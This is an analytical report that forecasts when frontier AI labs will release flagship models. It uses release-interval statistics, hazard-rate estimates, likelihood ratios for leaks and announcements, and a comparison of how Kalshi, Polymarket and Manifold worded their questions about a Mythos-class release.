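| Line | Model | General release | Days since previous | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – | Point |
| | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | Point |
| | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | Point |
| | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | Point |
| | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | Point |
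| | Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | New generation |
| | Opus 5.5 | 22 Sept 2026 | 60 | Point |
| Anthropic Fable | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – | New generation |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026 | 84 | Point |
| | Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | Point |
| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | New generation |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Point |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Point |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Point |
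| | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Point |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | Point |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 4 Sept 2026 | 57 | New generation |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 74 | Point |
| Google flagship | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | – | Point |
| | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 154 | New generation |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | Point |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 236 | New generation |
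| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 Nov 2026 | 28 | Point |

The OpenAI line leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February. Including it would split the 84-day gap before GPT-5.4 into gaps of 56 and 28 days.

| Line | Intervals | Median | Mean | Range | Median before a point release | Before a new generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 6 | 65 | 69 | 42–111 | 70 | 57 |
| Fable | 2 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 69–84 | 76.5 | – |
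| OpenAI | 7 | 74 | 67 | 29–97 | 75.5 | 57 |
| Google | 4 | 123.5 | 128 | 28–236 | 60.5 | 154, 236 |

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each began a new generation, and each came out 57 days after its company's previous model, a slightly shorter wait than for a typical point release. So a forecaster has no reason to allow extra time at these two companies on the grounds that the next flagship might begin a new generation.

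New generations of flagship models have recently come about a year apart. OpenAI took 393 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Google took 329 to go from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5 came 353 days after Opus 4.1, which was already an update to Opus 4. A forecast for GPT-7 should therefore start from about a year, not from OpenAI's median of 74 days. Another 393 days would put GPT-7 in early October 2027, but that projection is based on a single interval.

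Version numbers don't reliably show how much of a model is new. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes a bigger change than the name suggests, and Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 the first model of a new family. When forecasting whether a general release will include withheld capabilities, a newly trained model matters more than a round version number.

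### Which launches to count

Anthropic's release rate depends heavily on which series is counted. All the rows below end with Fable 5.2, and all except the Fable row start from Opus 4.1 in August 2025.

| Series | Launches after the first | Mean interval | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Claude model, including Sonnet and Haiku | 15 | 31 days | 24 days |
| Any Opus or Fable model | 9 | 51 days | 45 days |
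| Flagships: Opus up to 4.8, then Fable | 7 | 66 days | 70 days |
| Fable only | 2 | 76.5 days | 76.5 days |

A fifth series, public models called Mythos, has no launches at all.

The flagship series is the natural one to use for withheld capabilities, but it depends on which models count as flagships. SiliconANGLE reported that in Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Opus 5, the new model beat Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks. Yet *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the same launch, called Opus Anthropic's "once-flagship" line. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 45 days if Opus 5 counts as a flagship, and after 84 days if it doesn't. The 84-day figure is better for exploit writing, because Opus 5 was still well behind the model underlying Fable 5 in that area.

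OpenAI's cheaper models create the same problem. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna and then GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also lists GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Counting every model gives four launches in those 74 days, compared with one in the flagship series.

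The odds in prediction markets depend on which series of models a contract counts. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price in cents is roughly a probability in per cent. Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, compared two of these contracts on 1 September, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. One counted the next public model under either name and paid out that afternoon. The other required a public model called Mythos, so it did not pay out, and traders put the chance of such a release before 1 January at between 15% and 24%.

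### Turning intervals into a probability

Let *S(t)* be the share of past intervals that lasted longer than *t* days. If *s* days have passed since the last release, the chance of another within the next *t* days is

*1 − S(s + t) / S(s)*

Dividing excludes the intervals that ended by day *s*, because the current wait has already lasted that long. The fraction is the share of the remaining intervals that also continued past the end of the forecast period.

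On 5 December, GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for 18 days. All seven OpenAI intervals were longer than that, so *S(18)* is 1. Two of them, 84 and 97 days, were longer than 78 days, so *S(78)* is 2/7. The chance of a new OpenAI flagship within 60 days, by 3 February, is therefore 1 − 2/7, or 71%. The chance within 30 days is 14%, because only the 29-day interval ended between day 18 and day 48.

The same calculation is unreliable for Opus because only one earlier interval between Opus releases, of 111 days, was longer than the 74 days Opus 5.5 had been out on 5 December. The formula gives a 0% chance of a new Opus model within 30 days and a 100% chance within 60. Neither number is credible, since both depend entirely on when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

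Adding one imaginary interval, longer than any real one, corrects the false certainty of a 100% estimate. If the pace hasn't changed, the next interval is as likely to be the longest as any of the past ones, so with six past intervals it has a 1 in 7 chance of being the longest. For Opus, the 60-day estimate falls from 100% to 50%. The 30-day estimate stays at 0%, which a forecaster has to correct another way.

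### Assuming a constant hazard

The hazard is the chance that a release happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest assumption is that it never changes. If the mean interval is *m* days, the chance of a release on any given day is about 1/*m*, and the chance of at least one within *t* days is

*1 − e^(−t/m)*

The formula assumes a constant hazard, so it does not include the number of days already waited. The chance of a release in any given period is the same after a wait of 74 days as after a wait of 18.

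| Forecast from 5 December | Days waited | Past intervals | One long interval added | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagship within 30 days | 18 | 14% | 13% | 36% |
| OpenAI flagship within 60 days | 18 | 71% | 63% | 59% |
| New Opus within 30 days | 74 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| New Opus within 60 days | 74 | 100% | 50% | 58% |

The Opus figures describe Anthropic's ordinary rhythm and make no allowance for its November pause in general releases.

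Assuming a constant hazard overstates the chance of a release soon after the last one. Developers need time to train and test a successor, and they have little reason to replace a new flagship right away. None of the 13 intervals in the OpenAI and Opus lines was shorter than 29 days. If the hazard were constant at their average pace, the chance of seeing no interval shorter than that would be only about 1 in 200. For OpenAI in December, 14% is therefore a more sensible estimate of the chance of a release within 30 days than 36%.

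The one exception at Anthropic is Fable 5, which overtook Opus 4.8 as the company's top model only 12 days after Opus 4.8 came out. A developer with two product lines can launch a new top model soon after the last one.

Past intervals are a poor guide when the current wait is already longer than most of them, as it is for Opus. Only one of the six Opus intervals is longer than the current wait, so a constant hazard works better because it uses the mean of all six. That mean, 69 days, leaves out the 74 days since the last release. Including them gives 487 days for the six releases after Opus 4.1, or 81 days per release, which lowers the chance of a release within 30 days from 35% to 31%.

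The estimated chance of a launch depends more on which series of models is counted than on the method used. Assuming a constant hazard, the chance of a launch in an ordinary 30-day period is 62% for any Claude model, 44% for any Opus or Fable model, 37% for a new Anthropic flagship and 32% for a new Fable.

Neither choice matters much over a year. At OpenAI's average pace, the chance of a year without a new flagship is about 0.4%, and five or six launches are more likely. A forecaster with a distant deadline would do better to focus on what those models will contain and what their safeguards will block.

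Hari based his starting estimate for the Mythos contract on how often flagship models launch. He put the chance of another Mythos-class launch between 1 September and 1 January at 85%, and assumed that one public launch in four would carry the Mythos name, which gives about 21%. He offered both inputs as rough numbers, but simple calculations support both. Anthropic's six flagship intervals up to 1 September averaged 65 days, and a constant hazard at that rate over the remaining 122 days also gives 85%. Neither of the two public Mythos-class launches so far had used the name, so the cautious estimate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with *k* = 0 and *n* = 2, gives 1/4. The next Mythos-class launch came on 9 November, under the name Fable.

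Traders can also have information that past release intervals don't provide. Just before Fable 5.1 came out, the contract for a new public Mythos-class model by the end of October traded at 89 cents, implying a probability of about 89%. Fable 5 was then 83 days old, and a constant-hazard estimate based on the five earlier flagship intervals would have been about 63%. Unless the traders were lucky, most of the difference came from evidence about that particular launch.

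### Is the pace changing?

OpenAI's flagships show no clear trend. The first three intervals in the table average 70 days and the last three average 69.

Press comments on release pace have mostly reflected the latest interval. In April, The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 as It Pushes Toward an AI Super App* described launches in November, December, March and April as "an accelerated release cycle". It also put GPT-5.5 about a month after GPT-5.4, when the gap was seven weeks. By September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Both comments fit the intervals just before them, 49 days in April and 77 in July, but OpenAI's flagship release intervals vary between 29 and 97 days, so intervals like these will occur even if the overall pace doesn't change.

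The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. The first three Opus intervals average 85 days and the last three average 53, and each of the last three is shorter than any of the first three. If the order were random, this would happen one time in 20. Two facts weaken the case. The longest interval, 111 days, included the launch of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called the best model in the world for coding, so the public did not wait the full 111 days for a better Claude. The current wait for a new Opus had also reached 74 days on 5 December, longer than all but one of the completed intervals.

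Anthropic has clearly been launching more Claude models. It launched five in the first half of the period from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2 and ten in the second half. The number of Sonnet and Haiku models was the same in each half. The extra five were three Fable models, from a tier that did not exist before, and two more Opus models. The intervals between flagship releases since June, 84 and 69 days, are about average, even though a forecaster who counted every launch would conclude that Anthropic had doubled its pace.

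Google's smaller Flash models show how risky it is to extend a trend. From June 2025, the intervals between newly numbered versions were 183, 153, 63, 23 and 20 days. Extending that trend would have predicted another launch within about three weeks of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was released on 2 September, but the apparent successor, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, came 71 days later.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, after 236 days without a new flagship. It released another flagship, Carbon, 28 days later, and two cheaper Gemini 4 models in the eight days after that. On 1 December, it announced that requests to Argon, then seven weeks old, would soon go to Carbon automatically. Google may have started releasing flagships more often, or it may have released a single generation in several parts. Four intervals are too few to tell, so a forecaster should give some weight to both possibilities.

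The release dates so far support forecasting the next flagship from Anthropic or OpenAI from all the intervals since August 2025 rather than only the latest few. It is reasonable to allow for modest acceleration, especially as AI takes over more of the developers' own work, but the dates do not yet show much speeding up.

### Small samples, previews and changed plans

The next release interval often falls outside the range of past ones. If the pace is steady, this happens with probability 2/(*n* + 1) after *n* intervals, because the next interval is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1 and falls outside the range if it is the shortest or the longest. That probability is 25% for OpenAI's seven intervals and 67% for Fable's two, so a forecast that the next Fable will take between 69 and 84 days will probably be wrong even if the pace stays steady.

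Companies use the word "preview" in opposite ways, which causes a different kind of error. Claude Mythos Preview was closed to the public. Counting it as a release would split the 70 days between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 into gaps of 61 and 9 days, making Anthropic look faster than it was. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were also previews, but any developer could use them. Google reserves "generally available" for finished versions, and its changelog lists no such version of either model. A forecaster who counted only generally available models would miss both and find a 483-day gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon.

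Staggered launches are a less serious problem. GPT-5.5 went first to paying customers, and Quartz (2026) reported that developers would have to wait for API access because it needed "different safeguards". Which launch date is counted rarely changes a median much, but it can decide a forecast whose deadline falls in the same week. A staggered launch also affects which ability the public has, since a model may behave differently in the app and through the API.

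Some intervals also include delays unrelated to the developer's usual schedule, such as the government-requested postponement of GPT-5.6 that Holmberg (2026) described in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on 26 June, when the limited preview began, the intervals before and after it would have been 64 and 70 days instead of 77 and 57. OpenAI's median interval would have fallen only from 74 days to 70. Removing such delays from the record would be of little use, because similar ones can happen again.

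Forecasts based on past intervals should also account for any delay the developer has already announced. Assuming constant hazards, the daily launch rates are 1/66 for Anthropic, 1/67 for OpenAI and 1/128 for Google, which add up to one launch every 26 days. That gives a 68% chance that at least one of the three companies will release a new flagship within 30 days. If Anthropic's pause lasts the whole month, its rate drops to zero and the chance falls to 50%. Even that is probably too high for a forecast made on 5 December, when the newest flagships from OpenAI and Google were both less than four weeks old.

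## Signs that a general release is coming

Past release intervals provide a starting probability, and news about a particular model changes it. The strength of a sign is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears when a release follows divided by how often it appears when none does. A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

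Suppose a forecaster gives a restricted model a 30% chance of general release within 30 days, and the developer then says it expects to release the model "in the coming weeks". Suppose also, using invented figures, that developers say this before 60% of the releases that arrive within 30 days and in 10% of the cases where none arrives. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 6 gives odds of 18 to 7, or a 72% chance of release.

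Silence is evidence too. If the developer says nothing, the ratio is 40/90, or 0.44, and the forecast falls from 30% to 16%.

A sign's likelihood ratio depends on the question being forecast. An announcement that a release will come "in the coming weeks" is strong evidence about the next 30 days. It adds little to a two-year forecast, because a release in that time was already very likely, and it is no evidence that the public will be allowed to use the model to write exploits.

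### April to June 2026, one date at a time

The signs that preceded the launch of Fable 5 look more decisive now than they did at the time. A fairer test is to forecast whether Anthropic would put a Mythos-class model on general release by 30 June, updating the forecast using only what was public on each date.

On 7 April the deadline was 84 days away. None of the four earlier withheld abilities with known dates had returned that quickly, so the cautious estimate is 1/6, or 17%. The ratios below are judgements because there are too few cases to measure them.

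| Date (2026) | What became public | Ratio | Chance by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Plan to try new safeguards on an Opus model first | 1.5 | 23% |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 launches with those safeguards | 1.3 | 28% |
| 21 May | No launch so far | – | 16% |
| 22 May | General release "in the near future", once safeguards are stronger | 2.5 | 32% |
| 28 May | Mythos-class models for all customers "in the coming weeks" | 6 | 74% |
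| 2 June | About 150 more partners, safeguards still unfinished | 0.6 | 63% |
| 3–5 June | A new model name and reports of outside testing | 2 | 77% |
| 8 June | A journalist reports a public version "tomorrow" | 10 | 97% |

In its April announcement, Anthropic named a condition for release and a way of working towards it. But it also expected the partners' work to "continue for many months" and set the price they would pay once their free credits ran out. This evidence justified expecting a public Mythos-class model eventually, but probably not by June.

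Nine days later, Anthropic kept its promise by releasing Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detected and blocked high-risk cyber requests. It said the lessons from this trial would help it work towards a broad release, which it still called an "eventual goal". Anthropic had announced the trial in advance, so carrying it out mainly showed that the company was following its plan.

Five weeks then passed without a launch. If the daily chance of a launch stays constant, a 28% chance with 75 days left falls to 16% with 40 days left, even without discouraging news.

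In an update on 22 May, Anthropic replaced "eventual" with "in the near future". TestingCatalog (2026), a site that follows unreleased AI products, called this a notable shift the next day. The same update gave discouraging signs. Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards, and that maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to them. Anthropic had made safeguards, not patching, its condition for release, and it launched 18 days after the update with most of the patching presumably unfinished. Anyone who thought it was waiting for defenders to catch up would have expected a delay of months.

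The forecast should have passed 50% on 28 May. In its announcement of Opus 4.8 that day, Anthropic reported "swift progress" on the safeguards and said it expected to bring Mythos-class models to "all our customers" within weeks. It had not given a timeframe like this before, and the wording left little doubt about who would get access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, was harder to interpret. It added the 150 organisations, but said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the robust safeguards a general release required. A week later, Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough. It may have finished them that week, but more likely they were already close to final and Anthropic did not yet trust them. By launch day, outsiders in a bug bounty (a programme that pays people to find flaws) had spent over 1,000 hours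 on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Lowering the forecast was reasonable on the evidence available on 2 June, although it turned out to be the wrong direction.

The next signs came from people watching Anthropic's systems. On 3 June, the name "claude-oceanus-v1-p" appeared in the Claude Console, the site where developers manage their use of Claude. The next day, leo (2026) reported on X that Anthropic had just given a version called Oceanus to red teamers, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and that such testing usually starts about seven days before launch. TestingCatalog put the usual gap at a week or two and guessed that the launch would come in the second half of June. The seven-day estimate would have predicted 10 June, one day after the actual launch.

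On 8 June, the journalist Alex Heath reported that Anthropic planned to release a public version of Mythos the next day. According to The News International's *Anthropic to release Mythos AI publicly on June 9* (2026), Heath added that it would have "substantial guardrails" and would be less permissive on cyber tasks than the partners' version. All three points were correct. This was the most precise sign of the nine weeks, but it came only one day before the release.

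None of these signs justified expecting that the public would soon be able to use the model to write exploits. In every statement about general release, Anthropic made the release conditional on blocking dangerous uses, and Heath's report described a model with those blocks in place. A forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability of a release from 17% to 97% while keeping the probability that exploit writing would be "absorbed and open to all" close to zero.

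### The GPT-5.6 rumours

The signs before GPT-5.6 seemed just as promising, but they misled people who expected a public launch in June. The first came in mid-May, when a researcher known as Haider spotted a one-line entry for "gpt-5.6" in the logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The entry soon disappeared. Aixploria's *GPT-5.6 Spotted in Codex Logs* (2026) dates the discovery to 14 May, but WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 Just Showed Up in OpenAI's Codex Logs* (2026) already describes the situation as of 13 May.

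The entry was worth taking seriously because, as Aixploria noted, GPT-5.5 had appeared in the Codex logs 10 to 14 days before its launch. With the same lead time, GPT-5.6 would have launched by the end of May, but it did not. On 3 June, *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* (2026), a guide for developers, still cited only the log entry and the odds on a prediction market.

A second trace was the code name "kindle-alpha", which an X user called Chetaslua described as a release candidate on 5 June. *GPT-5.6 Preview* (Karanjkar, 2026) reports that a week later some Codex customers saw the name in the technical header of OpenAI's responses for about 18 hours. Karanjkar wrote that "three separate sources" then converged: developers who had completed requests too long for GPT-5.5, Codex logs that showed the code name, and a rise in the market's odds of a June release from 61% to over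 80%.

These three sources are not independent. The logs recorded the same header that had started the story, and by Karanjkar's own account the odds rose as reports of the header spread. The remaining evidence, the header and the long requests, could all have come from one trial of one model. It was decent evidence that OpenAI was testing something new, but much weaker evidence that the public would get it by 30 June.

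eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026) reported that OpenAI's documentation still listed GPT-5.5 as the latest flagship on 22 June. The article said rumours this specific meant either that a release was close or that people had no idea what they were talking about, and it leaned towards the first.

The rumours and the documentation were poor predictors of what came next. Four days later, OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported a promise of wider access within a few weeks. The public got the model on 9 July.

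The leaks were right that the model existed, and roughly right about when it would be ready. But a log entry can't show who will be allowed to use a model, and in this case the government requested a limited preview after the model was ready and before its general release. The original entry appeared eight weeks before general release, so it counts as a hit for a question with a 60-day limit but as a false alarm for one that closed on 30 June.

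### Counting one leak several times

Suppose the Codex log entry deserved a likelihood ratio of 5. Counted once, it would raise a 30% forecast to 68%. WaveSpeed, Aixploria and the developers' guide all report that same entry, so a forecaster who treated them as three independent reports would mistakenly multiply the odds by 5 three times, for a total of 125, and arrive at 98%.

Tracing each article back to whoever first saw or heard something helps forecasters avoid counting the same evidence twice. A later article should count only for what it adds, such as a second witness or a new document. The same applies to the prediction market, because traders read these articles too.

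Accurate news stories can also repeat a single source. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) both drew on Anthropic's sentence about the coming weeks. Both were correct, but a forecaster who had already read Anthropic's post had no reason to raise the forecast again.

Articles that repeat the same report can seem to disagree. The News International repeated Heath's report with the date 9 June, while McCann (2026), in *Claude Mythos Could Release as Early as Tomorrow*, gave 10 June. McCann's article appeared on 9 June, so it probably repeated "tomorrow" a day late. A forecaster who treated the two articles as separate sources would have mistaken this likely copying error for a disagreement about the date.

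### Ranking the signs

The signs below are listed from most to least useful for forecasts with a deadline within a month or two. Waits in the second and third columns are measured from the sign to general release, unless otherwise noted.

| Sign | Hits | False alarms and long waits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement with a time attached | Fable 5 (12 days), GPT-5.6 (13 days) | Vetted programmes took up to 84 and 119 days | High |
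| Journalist with an inside source | Fable 5 (1 day) | None, but only one case | High, very late |
| New model name in software | GPT-5.5 (10–14 days), Oceanus (6 days) | GPT-5.6 (8 weeks), leaked Mythos draft (75 days) | Low to moderate |
| Safeguard trial on a weaker model | Opus 4.7 (54 days) | None, but only one case | Low for weeks, moderate for a year |
| Wider vetted access | June expansion (7 days) | Later expansions did not open exploit writing to the public | Low |
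| Price cut | None in advance | Mythos 5.2 is cheaper and still restricted | None so far |

Developers have been prompt when they committed in writing to a time for a public launch. OpenAI said on 1 September that it would release Astra soon, and paying customers began to get the model three days later. Developers have been less prompt with vetted programmes, even when they used similar wording. On 9 June, Anthropic said that some biologists could join a trusted-access programme "in the coming weeks", and it had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. It also planned to open Mythos 5 to more cybersecurity organisations "soon", but the programme that let them apply for Mythos models began on 6 October.

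The 19-day suspension explains some of that delay. Companies may also move faster on a product they can sell to everyone. Either way, a forecaster should trust "coming weeks" less when it refers to vetted access, and should give a much smaller ratio to a goal with no date. Anthropic's "eventual goal" in April, for example, was equally consistent with a launch in 2028.

An exact date is an even better sign, but it tends to come just before the release. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave OpenAI's date for the public release only one day in advance.

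A press report is stronger evidence if the journalist has a source inside the company than if they are repeating something already public. Heath gave a date and described the product's limits, so the claim was easy to check and would have been embarrassing to get wrong. But one correct report isn't enough to estimate how often such reports are right, and people forget predictions of launches that never happened.

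**Model names.** Two of the four traces in the table were followed by a general release within 30 days, a rate of 50%, or odds of 1. In an ordinary 30-day period, the chance of a new flagship from Anthropic or OpenAI is about 37%, or odds of 0.59. This implies that a trace multiplies the odds by about 1.7, which raises a 30% forecast to only 42%. Even that may be too high, because model names that never lead to a release tend to go unreported.

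When a model's name leaks, the accompanying text can be more useful to forecasters than the name itself. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft post about Mythos that Anthropic had accidentally exposed. The draft described early access for organisations, to give them a head start in securing their software. Forecasters who read this plan would have predicted the restricted launch that came 12 days later, though they might have predicted a public launch if they had known only that a powerful new Claude model existed.

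If a company's official documentation lists a model with a price and a name customers can use to call it, that should count for much more than a line in a log, because the company has to write the entry on purpose. A missing entry is only weak evidence against a release, since OpenAI's documentation had no entry for GPT-5.6 four days before the preview.

**Safeguard trials.** A trial on a weaker model is useful for long-range forecasts because it shows that the developer is working on the condition it set for release, but it helps little in predicting the date. Five weeks into the Opus 4.7 trial, Anthropic said its safeguards were still too weak. Developers also add safeguards to a model because that model needs them, which may be why Sonnet 5.5 received stricter cyber limits in September. Forecasters should therefore count new safeguards as a trial only if the developer has said what they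 are a trial for.

**Wider vetted access.** A developer can approve more users either as a step toward a general release or as a substitute for one. The June expansion of access to Mythos came a week before Fable 5, but it would have made equal sense if Anthropic had planned to keep Mythos restricted for another year. Expansion may even be a slight sign that the block on writing exploits will stay in place for the general public, since it satisfies the professionals with the best case for lifting it.

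**Prices.** Anthropic cut prices by 60% between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, from $25 to $10 per million input tokens and from $125 to $50 per million output tokens. It announced the cut on the day it launched Fable 5, so the cut gave no advance notice of that launch. Mythos 5.2 costs even less, at $8 and $40, but Anthropic still sells it only to vetted users.

A falling price could show that a developer has enough computing capacity to serve the public. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June without waiting for ample capacity, planning to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks, charge for extra use, and restore it when it could. A price cut for vetted users several weeks before a public launch might be informative, but there hasn't been one yet.

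### Signs against a release

Statements that access to a product will stay limited are reliable for that product, but they are little help in predicting whether the underlying ability will be released in another one. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) correctly reported that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, but anyone could buy the same model that day as Fable 5.1.

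Company statements about timing can be useful for forecasting vetted access itself. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a more standardised access programme. The wait was 119 days, so this was a better guide than the "soon" in its own announcement that day.

A company's statement that its safeguards are not ready should lower the estimated chance of a release in the next few days much more than the chance of one in the next two months. Anthropic made such statements 18 days and 7 days before it released Fable 5. Its current pause on new frontier releases is stronger evidence against a coming release, but the events of June suggest the company might end the pause with little warning.

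The absence of these signs is stronger evidence against a release when the deadline is near. Anthropic gave no timeframe for a Mythos-class release until 12 days before Fable 5 launched. The model's name was visible 6 days before launch, and a press report appeared the day before. If a question closes in five days and none of these signs has appeared, a forecaster has good reason to go well below the probability that past intervals suggest. With three months left, their absence means very little, because signs like these may not appear until the last two weeks.

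## How the wording of a forecasting question changes its answer

People who correctly predicted that Anthropic would launch a public Mythos-class model in early June could lose money on Kalshi and make money on Polymarket, because the two exchanges had different resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a question ends in Yes or No. Kalshi required a public model called Mythos. Polymarket also accepted a public model that Anthropic described as Mythos-class, and Fable 5 was one.

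### Kalshi's two questions

Kalshi's name question would resolve to Yes "if Anthropic releases a model called Mythos" before a deadline, according to the rules Hari copied from the exchange's contract pages. The release had to be "to the public, outside of a closed beta", though Anthropic could limit it to an expensive subscription. Kalshi sold a separate contract for each of eight deadlines, from 15 June 2026 to 1 January 2027.

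The contract for a Mythos release before 1 August stood at 68% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for its partners. Octagon AI, which analyses Kalshi's markets, reports that the August contract fell from 92% to 10% that day. The 15 June contract fell from 61% to 1%.

Kalshi's class question required a public model from Anthropic's Mythos tier, "including models branded 'Mythos' or 'Fable'", and excluded Fable 5, which was already out. Fable 5.1 settled this question's October and November contracts as Yes on 1 September. The name question stayed open because Fable 5.1 did not have the required name and Mythos 5.1, which did, was available only to vetted organisations.

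By then, the name question had resolved No for its first four deadlines: 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September. Anthropic released no public model called Mythos in the next three months either, so the October, November and December contracts should also have resolved No. On 5 December, only the 1 January deadline remained.

### How Polymarket and Manifold counted Fable 5

Polymarket's question for 9 June accepted any public model with "Mythos" in its name, or one that Anthropic "officially describes as a 'Mythos-class' model or similar". Anthropic used the term "Mythos-class" in the first sentence of its launch post for Fable 5, leaving little room for dispute. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) records that the question resolved to Yes. A related Polymarket question asked for the exact release date. Fable 5 had qualified on 9 June, so the answer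 "10 June" soon traded below one cent, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades.

An older Polymarket wording was stricter. Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* reproduces it and lists a price of 21% for a release by 30 June. The model had to be named Claude Mythos, or Anthropic or "a consensus of credible reporting" had to confirm that it was the model from the March leak. Fable 5 did not meet the literal terms, because it had a different name and was a successor to the leaked model. Yet the 15 June contract, which used this wording, traded at 99.9 cents for Yes after the launch, according to Struct.

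Press coverage may explain that price. Axios wrote that Anthropic had first deemed "this model" too disruptive and then released a public version of it. A photo caption in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) also described the new model as the one Anthropic had once considered too dangerous. Both descriptions were imprecise, but the rule let a consensus of reporting settle the point.

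People who read the question literally were right on Kalshi but, judging by the price, wrong on Polymarket. Orrery's *The market moved* shows that Polymarket's 15 June contract rose 57.4 points in 24 hours, to 100 cents, around the time Kalshi's contract for the same deadline collapsed.

The play-money forecasting site Manifold hosted the question *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*. It required a public model to match Mythos Preview on at least three of five coding benchmarks, including 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs. Only scores on the benchmarks' official leaderboards counted. However, a public model that Anthropic positioned as an equal or better successor would settle the question immediately, without any scores.

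Fable 5 should qualify under that exception because it is the public version of Mythos Preview's successor, which would make the answer June. Without the exception, the answer would have depended on whether anyone submitted results to the leaderboards. The five benchmarks test ordinary programming, so they are a poor measure of whether exploit writing has returned, as Opus 5 showed.

| Question | What it required | Result for Fable 5 |
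|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, name | Public model called Mythos | No |
| Kalshi, class | Public Mythos-tier model other than Fable 5 | Excluded; Fable 5.1 gave Yes |
| Polymarket, by 9 June | Public model named Mythos or described as Mythos-class | Yes |
| Polymarket, older wording | Public model named Claude Mythos, or the leaked model | 99.9 cents for Yes |
| Manifold, coding | Three of five scores, or an equal or better successor | Should be Yes, in June |
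| Manifold, name | Public model named Mythos before 2028 | Not enough for Yes |

### Scoring the 92% forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The name question ended in No for 1 August, and the 92% forecast scores

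*(0.92 − 0)² = 0.85*

An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the contract had used Polymarket's class wording, it would have resolved Yes, and the same 92% forecast would have scored (0.92 − 1)², or 0.006, which is more than 130 times better than its score under the actual wording.

A single bad score doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a true probability of 92% fail to happen about one time in twelve. What matters is how good the probability was given the evidence. Suppose the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The average score is then

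*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so forecasters can't reduce it. The squared term is the penalty for giving a forecast *q* that differs from *p*. Forecasters therefore get their best average score by giving their honest probability for the question as written.

For the name question, the probability was the chance of a public launch multiplied by the chance that the launched model would be called Mythos. Manifold's *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?* stood at 59% in April, and its *Which of the following will be true about the rumored “Claude Mythos”?* had 68% for that name on release. With the 97% chance of a launch that the public evidence supported by 8 June, these figures give between 57% and 66%. Such a forecast would still have favored the wrong outcome, but it would have scored 0.33 to 0.44, about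 half the penalty or less.

Even those figures are probably too high. The 59% was the chance that any public model would carry the name before 2028, so it included launches long after August.

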